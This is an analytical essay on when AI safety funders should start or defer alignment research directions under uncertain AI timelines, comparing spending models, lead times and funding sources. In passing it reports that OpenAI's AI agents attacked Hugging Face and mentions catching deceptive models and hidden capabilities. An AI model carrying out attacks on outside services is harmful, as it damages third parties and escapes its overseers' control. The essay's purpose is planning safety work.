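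The 36 and 56 percent figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. The critic of the single-funder assumption pointed out that the value of spending during a warning changes with the unit of money. Research grows with spending to the power 0.3 before a warning and 0.05 during one. If the unit is a million dollars, spending $400 million a year is only 22 percent as productive during a warning as before it. If the unit is a billion, the same spending is 26 percent more productive during the warning. Cook replied that the main results assume no warning, and that measuring money in millions keeps late spending less productive, as intended. The problem therefore doesn't affect the spending rates in the table above, but it still affects the estimated gain from a warning.

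Better forecasts can also help before any alarm. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook 2022) compared two forecasts of when AI will arrive, one with a median of 2027 and one with a median of 2039. A funder who was nearly certain of the later forecast and then became convinced of the earlier one raised its discounted chance of success by 40 percent by changing its plan. A funder who moved from the earlier forecast to the later one gained 20 percent. Changing the plan after a small change of mind gained almost nothing, and a funder whose confidence in the earlier forecast rose from 40 to 60 percent could keep nearly the same plan. This fits the earlier result that most new forecasts should not change the decision on a three-year direction.

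### Inputs that are out of date

Cook and Corlouer, writing in October 2022, counted $32.3 billion held by donors sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways to do good. They assumed that at least $4 billion of it would go to AI risk. More than half of the total was Sam Bankman-Fried's estimated $17 billion, which vanished when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. When they tested halving the starting money, the discounted chance of success fell from 32 to 22 percent. A funder with much less money also does better to spend more slowly. Donors' wealth has changed again since then, so the 2022 total and its 20 percent growth rate are not a sound basis for present decisions.

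The forecasts have changed too. Cook and Corlouer took a median of 2040 from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and treated 2030 as the short-timeline case. Sarma and colleagues found that several independent forecasting methods had moved toward earlier dates by April 2026. A later forecast from the AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65 percent chance of AI arriving before 2028, which is earlier than anything in the table. Cook and Corlouer's distribution also gives AI very little chance of arriving in the first few years. They note that in a related model, a greater chance would raise the initial spending rate.

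Someone whose median forecast for transformative AI is 2030 now has about half as much time left as they would have had in 2022, so the old spending rate of 25 to 35 percent a year is probably too low for them. With a hazard rate of 0.6 and a 5 percent return, the simple formula gives a rate of 84 percent a year. No funder could spend that fast without greatly lowering its standards, and some of the work would finish too late. Sarma and colleagues warn that many preparations may not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right.

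### Safety work inside an AI company

Gan studies the period in which AI might improve fastest, from the point where it fully automates software engineering to the point where it outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The company gives half of its computing power to making its models more capable, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

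Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, K. The chance per month of a catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, is

[h(F) + k(F) × F′] × e^(−K).

F is the capability of the company's best model, and F′ is how fast that capability is rising. The first term is the danger of using a model that capable, and the second is the danger of training a stronger one. Knowledge reduces both. At the usual 5 percent share, a month of safety research lowers all later danger by about 8 percent. Earlier research therefore protects more of the period, from all of it for research in the first month to almost none for research in the last.

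Suppose the company moves computing power from customers to safety work, giving up 11.5 percent of the value of its services during the 18 months. If it keeps safety's share of computing power constant, that share can be about 15 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If it concentrates the safety work early, the probability falls to 51 percent for the same loss of value to customers. The best plan Gan found starts with more than a third of computing power in safety and returns to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. A simpler plan, with 26 percent at first and 5 percent later, lowers the probability to 52 percent.

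These percentages follow from risks that Gan assumes. The 75 percent risk at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the beginning would lower the risk to 40 percent. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead, the same early plan lowers it to 14 percent. The starting figure affects the size of the benefit from working early but not the case for doing so.

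Early work also costs customers less, because models are weaker and computing power is scarcer at the beginning, so customers lose less when a given share goes to safety. Three forces therefore push safety work forward, and only discounting pushes it back. The share for safety should rise relative to the share for customers only if the monthly growth in the productivity of safety research exceeds

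λ/A + G/2 − r + (μ/2) × F′.

In this formula, λ is the current monthly danger, A is the total danger still ahead, G is the growth rate of computing power, r is the discount rate, and μ measures how much service to customers improves as models get better. In Gan's scenario, productivity would have to grow by more than 5.5 percent a month and more than triple over the period. Even that might not be enough, because productivity growth also has to overcome λ/A.

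The result depends partly on how computing power affects the output of safety research. Gan assumes that output depends on safety's share of all computing power, so ten times as many chips at the same share produce no more knowledge. If output instead grew with the square root of the amount safety research uses, the growth of computing power would no longer favor early work, although the other two forces still would. The case for working early is also weaker if knowledge loses relevance as models improve.

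*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) tests the last point with a 12-month pause in which the company switches from capability research to safety research. The table shows when the pause should begin.

| Growth in safety productivity over the period | Early knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
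| None | All | 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Triples | All | 0 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| None | Half | 2.1 | 31 percent | 31 percent |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 30 percent | 27 percent |

Waiting helps noticeably only if later research is much more productive and early research loses much of its value. Even then, choosing the best month instead of the first lowers the risk by only about three percentage points. This supports deferral less strongly than Ord's argument about research on distant threats, but Gan considers a period of 18 months, while Ord considered decades.

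Starting a pause too late can increase total danger. A month of pause reduces total danger by m × A − w, where m is the knowledge gained in a month and w is the monthly danger of the model already in use. At the usual safety share, this reduction is 0.117 at the beginning and becomes negative after about 16 months, because the model in use is already dangerous by then and little of the period remains for new knowledge to make safer.

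In Gan's model, computing power used for safety research this month lowers the danger this month. The research in the running example takes three years, twice as long as the entire period the model covers. Gan's result therefore applies best to work whose partial results a company can use immediately, such as improvements to tests and monitoring. Gan acknowledges that the model covers only one company and leaves out how rivals would respond.

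### Why a spending rate can't settle a single grant

The three models answer different questions from the one facing a funder with a particular research direction.

| Model | What is chosen | What waiting earns | What the deadline does | What is learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dickens | Share of capital spent each decade | Investment returns | Ends research, which must have reached the threshold | Only whether AI has arrived |
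| Cook and Corlouer | Yearly spending on research and influence | Investment returns and growth in donors' wealth | Fixes preparedness and so the chance of success | Whether AI has arrived, and its date if there is a warning |
| Gan | Shares of computing power | More computing power and better models | Limits the delay of each new level of capability to 12 months | General safety knowledge, which lowers all later danger |

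In the first two models, a unit of money spent on research in a given year adds the same amount whichever direction it funds. The funder never learns that one direction is good and another is bad. Waiting therefore earns interest but does not provide the knowledge that makes the deferral option valuable. A perfect forecast of the arrival date would not provide that knowledge either.

A model of the total spending rate can't distinguish between plans that set aside the same amounts in the same years, even when one plan is worth more. Suppose a funder sets aside 10 this year and 10 next year for two directions, each of which costs 10 and takes three years. The first is the running example, and a year of waiting will reveal whether it is good. The second is certain to succeed and worth 160, the same expected benefit as the first. At a hazard rate of 0.2, starting the certain direction now and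 deferring the uncertain one is worth 146.4, while the reverse order is worth 141.5. The difference of 4.9 is the money the funder expects to save by not funding the uncertain direction if it turns out to be bad.

A funder can still use the models when deciding on a single grant, to estimate what unspent money is worth. The running example counts the 6 saved by waiting at face value. If the funder is already spending far too slowly, it will probably spend that 6 badly or still hold it when AI arrives. If saved money is worth only half as much as money spent well now, the gain from waiting falls from 6 to 3. A funder who expects to earn 50 percent on its investments and has time to spend the proceeds should value the same saving at 9. Both adjustments are small compared with the loss from finishing late, so the lead time and the date of the next informative result usually matter more to a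 single grant than the funder's overall spending rate.

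## Which alignment directions lose most by waiting

A funder may be right to start one alignment direction now and defer another. To decide, the funder can ask how long the work takes, what they would learn by waiting a year, whether AI could soon do the work, and whether a small grant now would keep the choice open.

### Why short projects can lose more than long ones

The directions with the longest lead times have to start first if the deadline is known, but if it is unknown, waiting often does more harm to short projects. The table changes only the lead time in the running example. An even chance of transformative AI within two years means a hazard rate of about 0.35 per year, and an even chance within ten years means about 0.07.

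| Lead time | Even chance within two years: start now | Wait a year | Even chance within ten years: start now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 103 | 77 | 139 | 136 |
| 3 years | 47 | 37 | 120 | 118 |
| 5 years | 18 | 17 | 103 | 102 |
| 8 years | 0 | 4 | 82 | 82 |

If transformative AI has an even chance of arriving within two years, waiting a year loses 26 points on the one-year direction but only 1 on the five-year direction. The one-year project would probably have finished in time without the delay, while the five-year project would probably be late anyway. If transformative AI has an even chance of arriving within ten years, a year's delay makes little difference at any of these lead times, and the other three questions matter more.

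All these figures assume that waiting reveals whether the direction is good. If it reveals nothing, a one-year direction in the two-year case is worth only 73 after the wait, and a three-year direction only 33. If it does reveal the answer, faster research could make up for the rest of the loss. In the two-year case, research would have to become about 5.3 times as fast within the year for the one-year direction, but only about 1.25 times as fast for the three-year direction. However, a team that started the three-year work today could also adopt the faster tools, which raises the required speedup from 1.25 times to about 4.5 times.

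The next table applies the four questions to five kinds of work. Two of the five are split because the answers vary so much within each. The lead times are guesses, and the last two columns separate what is known from the assumptions behind each judgment.

| Direction | Even chance within two years | Even chance within ten years | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Full start | Staged | A major assessment took 11 weeks | Somebody acts on the results |
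| Practical interpretability | Staged | Staged | A leading team has moved to it | Early results show which tools work |
| Complete reverse-engineering of models | No new funding | Wait | AI companies fund interpretability themselves | It takes five years or more |
| Scalable oversight | Full start, for the first AI researchers only | Full start | Success is hard to measure | It takes about three years |
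| Foundational theory | Small first stage | Staged | Results so far cover simple networks | It takes about eight years |
| Training students | No new funding | Full start | None on how long training takes | Students need about five years |
| Retraining experienced researchers | Full start | Full start | Many have already switched | They need about six months |

### Evaluations and scalable oversight

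Evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and how it behaves, can produce results quickly, as METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic showed. Jurkovic recommends that outside groups measure AI progress, the automation of AI research and how companies divide their computing power, because a pause in development would need these measurements. Jurkovic also wants outsiders working inside the companies to investigate incidents and look for hidden capabilities. A funder who waits a year will have newer models to test but will have missed the chance to find out in time whether this year's models were dangerous.

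AI systems can already run many tests, but designing them is harder to automate. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates alignment experiments from the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. He expects AI agents to do many of the experiments soon because ordinary AI research uses the same skills, so he sees little need to speed up that automation. Conceptual work is harder to automate because there is no reliable way to tell whether it is making progress. If experiments are automated first, they will be only as useful as the measures people give them, so he thinks better measures have become more urgent.

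A poor measure of alignment could do harm. Cotton-Barratt suggests that people may turn out to be better at designing training that aligns a system than at measuring how aligned it is. If so, optimizing for the best available score could give worse results than following their judgment about training. So a funder should pay both to develop a test and to check that it measures what it is meant to measure.

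If transformative AI is probably ten years away, a test written for next year's models may need replacing several times. Funding this work in stages makes sense because the funder can renew a grant if the test still catches problems in newer models. If transformative AI is two years away, the whole project may last less than a year, so there is little to divide into stages.

Scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems on work that people can't fully check, is much harder to score. Chen and colleagues give it as an example of a task that is hard to supervise, along with getting a model to reveal what it knows. Their AI agents' success on measurable failures is therefore weak evidence that AI could soon take over oversight research. Delegating that research would also raise the problem it is supposed to solve.

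This difficulty is also a reason to prefer a full start. Suppose the first year of a three-year direction costs 2, as in the earlier two-stage example. In the two-year case, staging without a pause is worth 52 and a full start 47. But staging loses that advantage if the review wrongly stops more than about 11 percent of good projects, or more than 4 percent in the ten-year case. Reviewers in a field without agreed measures of success probably make more mistakes than that, though nobody seems to have counted them. A funder could instead promise three years of money and cancel only after a clear failure.

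In the two-year case, a general solution to oversight would probably come too late. Working out how to supervise the first AI systems that do alignment research is a narrower and more promising problem, and Jurkovic wants some people working on it in case superintelligence arrives soon. They could also try to persuade AI companies to give up more for safety, including some computing power and capability.

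### Interpretability after its change of direction

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team moved over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to what they call pragmatic interpretability. The team now works on problems that suit its skills and directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, and it measures progress by experiment.

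A shorter deadline would favor this change, but so would disappointment with the earlier approach, so the change is not clear evidence that the team was responding to time pressure. In the discussion Braun started, Buck wished interpretability researchers had adopted the pragmatic attitude earlier, or at least been more careful in claiming progress on ambitious goals. Whoever was right, requiring a project to show that its tool helps with a real task, such as catching a deceptive model, would give a funder something to judge after the first stage.

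Complete reverse-engineering is a better candidate for waiting, at least in the ten-year case, because AI companies pay for a lot of interpretability research themselves. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic intends to continue its interpretability research in-house. If companies publish what they find, a funder can learn from it for free. At a lead time of five years, waiting loses about 1 in the ten-year case, and less if the companies would do the work anyway.

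The judgment against new funding in the two-year case can hold even though the table of lead times gives a five-year direction a value of 18. That value assumes that success would be worth as much as in the running example and that nobody else would achieve it. If companies would achieve two-thirds of the benefit without the grant, the grant's expected benefit falls from 28 to about 9, less than its cost of 10. The two-thirds figure is a guess, and a funder who thinks a project is neglected should reach a different answer.

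### Foundational theory

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, hopes to estimate how often an AI model would do something catastrophic without waiting to see it happen. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) gives a personal account of the plan. Researchers would detect structure as it forms in a model during training and use it to improve a mathematical estimate of the model's behavior. They would then train the model until the estimated chance of catastrophe was acceptably small.

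Testing a model on a thousand inputs can miss a failure that happens once in a million. ARC instead wants to infer the risk from the model's internal parameters. Its guiding idea, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network there should be a way to do this at least as accurately, on average, as running the network on random inputs using the same amount of compute. One of ARC's best results does this for multilayer perceptrons, which are much simpler than modern language models. The method estimates a network's average output on random inputs, and its accuracy is measured as an average over random settings of the network's parameters.

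Winer lists four ingredients that the plan needs, plus one optional one:

- estimators that work for a wide range of computations
- tools that find structure during training and use it to improve the estimates
- a way to handle real inputs, such as the questions people type into ChatGPT, instead of random ones
- a precise mathematical statement of which behavior is good
- optionally, a way to tell whether a model's outputs look good for the right reasons

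Getting from random perceptrons to a trained language model seems likely to take many years, though the table's lead time of eight years is an assumption. The work may be easier to speed up than that figure implies. Winer calls the work on estimators extremely parallelizable, because different academics could each take a type of computation they know well. It also has a clear target, matching the accuracy of sampling, so AI agents could probably help a great deal. Stating which behavior is good has no such target, and more people or faster AI might not shorten that work much.

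Theory therefore suits a small first stage even when time is short. A funder could pay academics to extend the estimators to one or two new types of network, and pay ARC's researchers to write down the remaining problems precisely enough for AI systems to attempt them. Winer says each new type of network still brings important lessons, so the funder would learn something from the first stage. In the ten-year case, an eight-year direction is worth 82 if the funder starts now. Waiting a year is also worth 82 if the answer emerges in that year, but it probably wouldn't, because few others do this work. Waiting is then worth 76.

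*CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a different theoretical program, the Center on Long-Term Risk's work on safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how AI systems bargain that would leave every side at least as well off as before. Transformative AI systems will probably be better placed to carry out such changes than people are now, so the program leaves that work to them and tries to keep it possible. People or AI systems may make early commitments that rule the changes out or remove other parties' reasons to agree to them.

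The group therefore studies how to recognize such commitments, how to persuade AI companies to keep the option open, and how to prepare the subject for AI researchers. This work could preserve the option to do more later, though nobody knows how long that option will last or whether it will prove valuable. Funding the preparation now and deferring the rest seems sensible at either deadline if the danger of early commitments is real, but the argument for that danger is theoretical.

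### Training new researchers

The value of training depends on how many years of research it adds before transformative AI arrives. Suppose an experienced scientist needs six months to become useful in alignment research, while a student needs five years. In the two-year case, the scientist contributes an average of 2.4 years of work before transformative AI arrives, and the student contributes half a year. In the ten-year case, the averages are 13.9 and 10.2 years. A funder who expects transformative AI soon should therefore strongly prefer the scientist, but one who expects it later has much less reason to.

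Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) agrees that outreach to school and college students is worth much less if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027 than if this happens in 2035 or 2045. It gives no measurements of how long people take to become useful, so the six months and five years remain assumptions.

There is better evidence that experienced people can switch to alignment research. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* reports that the foundation had seen many researchers do so over the previous few years, and it invited applications even from people who had barely thought about the topics. The grants ranged from quick payments for access to AI models to money for starting organizations. A small grant for model access lets a scientist try alignment research before leaving another job. The funder also learns about that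 person, which it would not do by waiting.

AI agents could reduce demand for junior researchers who run experiments and increase demand for people who can judge the results. Training programs that teach both skills may become less valuable within a year or two, so a program that starts at full scale in the ten-year case should not fix its course content for ten years.

### Plans that changed because of time

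In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both had left. Leike said publicly that safety had come second to new products and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

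The plan ended because of people and priorities, not because a new forecast had made it obsolete. A funder should count this as a separate risk of long projects inside companies. If the company has a 20 percent chance of losing interest each year, a four-year project has a 41 percent chance of surviving, even without considering transformative AI. The 20 percent is invented, but the plan ended one year into its four, which shows that the risk isn't negligible. The same plan restarted now would finish in late 2030 and, in the two-year case, would have a one in four chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives.

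Open Philanthropy gave the approach of transformative AI as a reason for its 2025 request for proposals, saying it saw another opportunity to speed up technical research with its money. It planned to spend $40 million and was ready to spend substantially more if it received enough good applications. This changed how much the foundation would fund at once, and the request covered many directions, including some with long lead times.

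Individual researchers have made sharper changes. Jurkovic pushed a forecast back by two years in February, then brought it forward by two years in November, and now thinks that most people in AI safety without technical jobs should change what they are doing. Someone who followed each forecast closely would have had reason to change plans twice in 2026. The more durable changes described here, at DeepMind and the Center on Long-Term Risk, led to work that would be useful under several forecasts.

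### Which timelines to plan for

A January 2026 note from Forethought, which studies how to prepare for advanced AI, disputes the common view that people should concentrate on short timelines because effort achieves most there. The note, which is presented as rough, separates the probability of a timeline from its leverage, meaning how much good a given effort would do if that timeline came true.

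Short timelines have advantages by this measure. Few people are working on the problem, so each one matters more, and an AI takeover is more likely, so there is more risk to reduce. But longer timelines give the field time to grow. The note puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25 percent a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, the community's resources would grow to between two and six times their starting size.

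The authors also ask how good the future would be if AI did not take over. Each estimated the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, having people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding serious mistakes as those people refine their values and bargain with one another. Multiplying these four probabilities gives a score for each timeline.

| Full automation of AI research by the end of | One author's score | The other author's score |
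|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |

By these estimates, preventing a takeover is worth 29 or 54 percent more in the 2035 case. A project that would lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 would therefore have to lower it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027 to do as much good. The main difference is that a slower transition makes it harder for a few people to seize power. (Both authors give 2045 a lower score than 2035, largely because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.)

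Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start at once can plausibly achieve much more if transformative AI arrives soon, and should concentrate on that case. It thinks funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035. If transformative AI comes by 2027, the field will be short of people, and few projects could make good use of tens of billions of dollars in the time left. If it comes later, funders can build organizations gradually and may be able to pay for research by large numbers of AI systems that people can still control.

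The scores are the weakest part of this argument. The note says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 ahead. The scores also deliberately leave out the probability of each timeline, which a funder has to factor in. If a funder thinks the 2027 case is twice as likely as the 2035 case, and success in 2035 is worth 1.4 times as much, a project aimed at 2027 needs to reduce risk by only 0.7 times as much as one aimed at 2035 to be worth as much. The note also appeared ten months before METR's assessment led several forecasters to expect AI sooner.

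The advice to funders is also about whole budgets. Even if nobody could spend $30 billion well by the end of 2027, that is no reason to refuse a good evaluation project that needs $2 million. Planning for 2035 doesn't mean keeping the money until then, either. The note says that some work for long timelines loses value if it is delayed, and training students is a good example.

Jurkovic argues from a much shorter forecast. If superintelligence may arrive in early 2028, and the leading company has not solved alignment by the time AI is rapidly improving itself, then in many cases only a pause or a sharp slowdown within the next 6 to 12 months would prevent a catastrophe. Jurkovic therefore recommends three kinds of advocacy to people in nontechnical roles:

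- persuading AI companies to slow down without waiting for a government
- lobbying California for a law or executive order that would force them to
- lobbying the federal government, if an incident about ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face happens within six months

This advice is strong because it starts from when a result is needed. A campaign that would succeed in 2030 is no help in Jurkovic's scenario, just as a three-year research project is no help if transformative AI arrives in two. Its weaknesses are that the forecast rests heavily on METR's mostly redacted evidence and that the advocacy may not work so quickly. California or a group of rival companies would have to accept large sacrifices within a year, and one of the three campaigns depends on an incident that may never happen.

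Winning a pause would also make longer research more valuable. In the earlier example, a two-year pause raised the value of starting from 16 to 78. A field that moved almost everyone into advocacy could win its pause but have too little research under way to use it well. Jurkovic partly guards against this by keeping some people on alignment and control, though it is unclear how many would be enough. Unlike a single researcher choosing a job, a funder can support both advocacy and research.

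In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi thinks the field puts too much into plans for AI arriving within ten years, at the expense of plans for a longer wait. If so, the next grant might do more good supporting plans for a longer wait, even if the funder thinks short timelines are more likely. This depends on how quickly the returns to urgent work fall as funding grows. If evaluation groups have more good projects than they can fund, the field's overall balance between short and long timelines is a poor guide to where the next grant should go.

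Someone who plans for two years and gets ten will still have time to change plans, but someone who makes the opposite mistake won't. This favors the short plan, but that plan has risks too. A funder who rejects every student until 2030 won't then have students with three years of experience. The choice of forecast matters most for students and foundational theory. It matters less for most directions in the table, because evaluations, practical interpretability, oversight of AI researchers and retraining are worth starting under either forecast.

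### Money that funders can't easily spend yet

Much of the money that might pay for an early start comes from AI companies. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026. The company has pledged 5 percent of its shares, about $75 billion at that price, and its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of theirs. The article also reports that roughly half the employees take part in a donation-matching program.

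Little of this is available for alignment grants today. After a company goes public, its employees usually can't sell their shares for up to six months. If Anthropic's employees face the full six months, those with no other savings can't fund much before May 2027. The pledged 5 percent may not go to alignment at all. Anthropic says its safety research will stay inside the company and the new fund is for other kinds of giving, such as helping with AI's effects on jobs.

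In the two-year case, a six-month delay with no new information reduces the value of a three-year direction from 47 to 39. To avoid this loss, a funder with cash could pay for the work now and ask a future donor to take over the cost. Even if arranging this cost 7 on a grant of 10, it would be slightly better than waiting for the shares. The funder would need a donor whose promise they trust and a share price that holds up until the donor pays.

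Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI had both gone public, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, but the projection covers every cause and is not a commitment. Stan's main concern is that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' share prices. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

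The largest donors are exposed in the same way. In *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, Jacobine (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, held an early stake in Anthropic expected to be worth billions. In the questions for grantmakers, Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to AI safety, both have much of their wealth tied to AI. The OpenAI Foundation is exposed even more directly through its 26 percent stake in OpenAI, worth about $130 billion.

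In the running example, starting a three-year direction is worth 78 at a hazard rate of 0.2 and 128 at 0.05, because slower AI gives the research a better chance of finishing in time. This goes against the earlier suggestion that safety funding would matter less after a crash because AI would have slowed. The money would disappear just when long projects had become more promising. Chen also points out that a crash might not slow AI, since a government could shut down Anthropic and favor a rival. Funders who hold Anthropic shares would then have less money and no extra time.

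The case for staging is weaker when the second payment depends on AI shares, because a crash could leave the funder unable to make it. In the ten-year case, a 4 percent chance of missing the second payment is enough to make staging a three-year direction no better than paying for it all at once. Claude estimated for one of Chen's commenters that there was a 10 percent chance of a crash within two years, which works out at about 5 percent in the first year. A funder can avoid the problem by selling enough shares at the start to cover both payments and holding the second in cash.

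More money would not remove the shortage of people who can judge grants. Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote in a comment no later than early 2025 that the foundation's capacity to make grants had limited its technical safety funding for a year or two. This was partly because it had trouble hiring grantmakers with technical skill. The foundation had also looked for opportunities it was missing and found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

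Lightcone Commons, a platform that has completed its first round of grants, tries to make better use of existing evaluators by letting several funders rely on the same ones. Funders can also share the cost of a project. They commit nothing in advance and can leave at any time, so new donors can join easily, but a team has little assurance of funding in its second or third year. A donor who uses such a platform to support a three-year research direction should make a separate promise to that team.

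Existing teams can't absorb unlimited money either, and Forethought expects that short timelines would leave too little time to start many new projects or to train and supervise the people they need. In the two-year case, a good candidate with a one-year lead time loses about 3 for each month in the queue, and one with a five-year lead time loses about 0.5, if nobody learns anything in the meantime. A grantmaker who can't review everything at once should therefore usually start with the short projects, unless a long one is about to lose its team.
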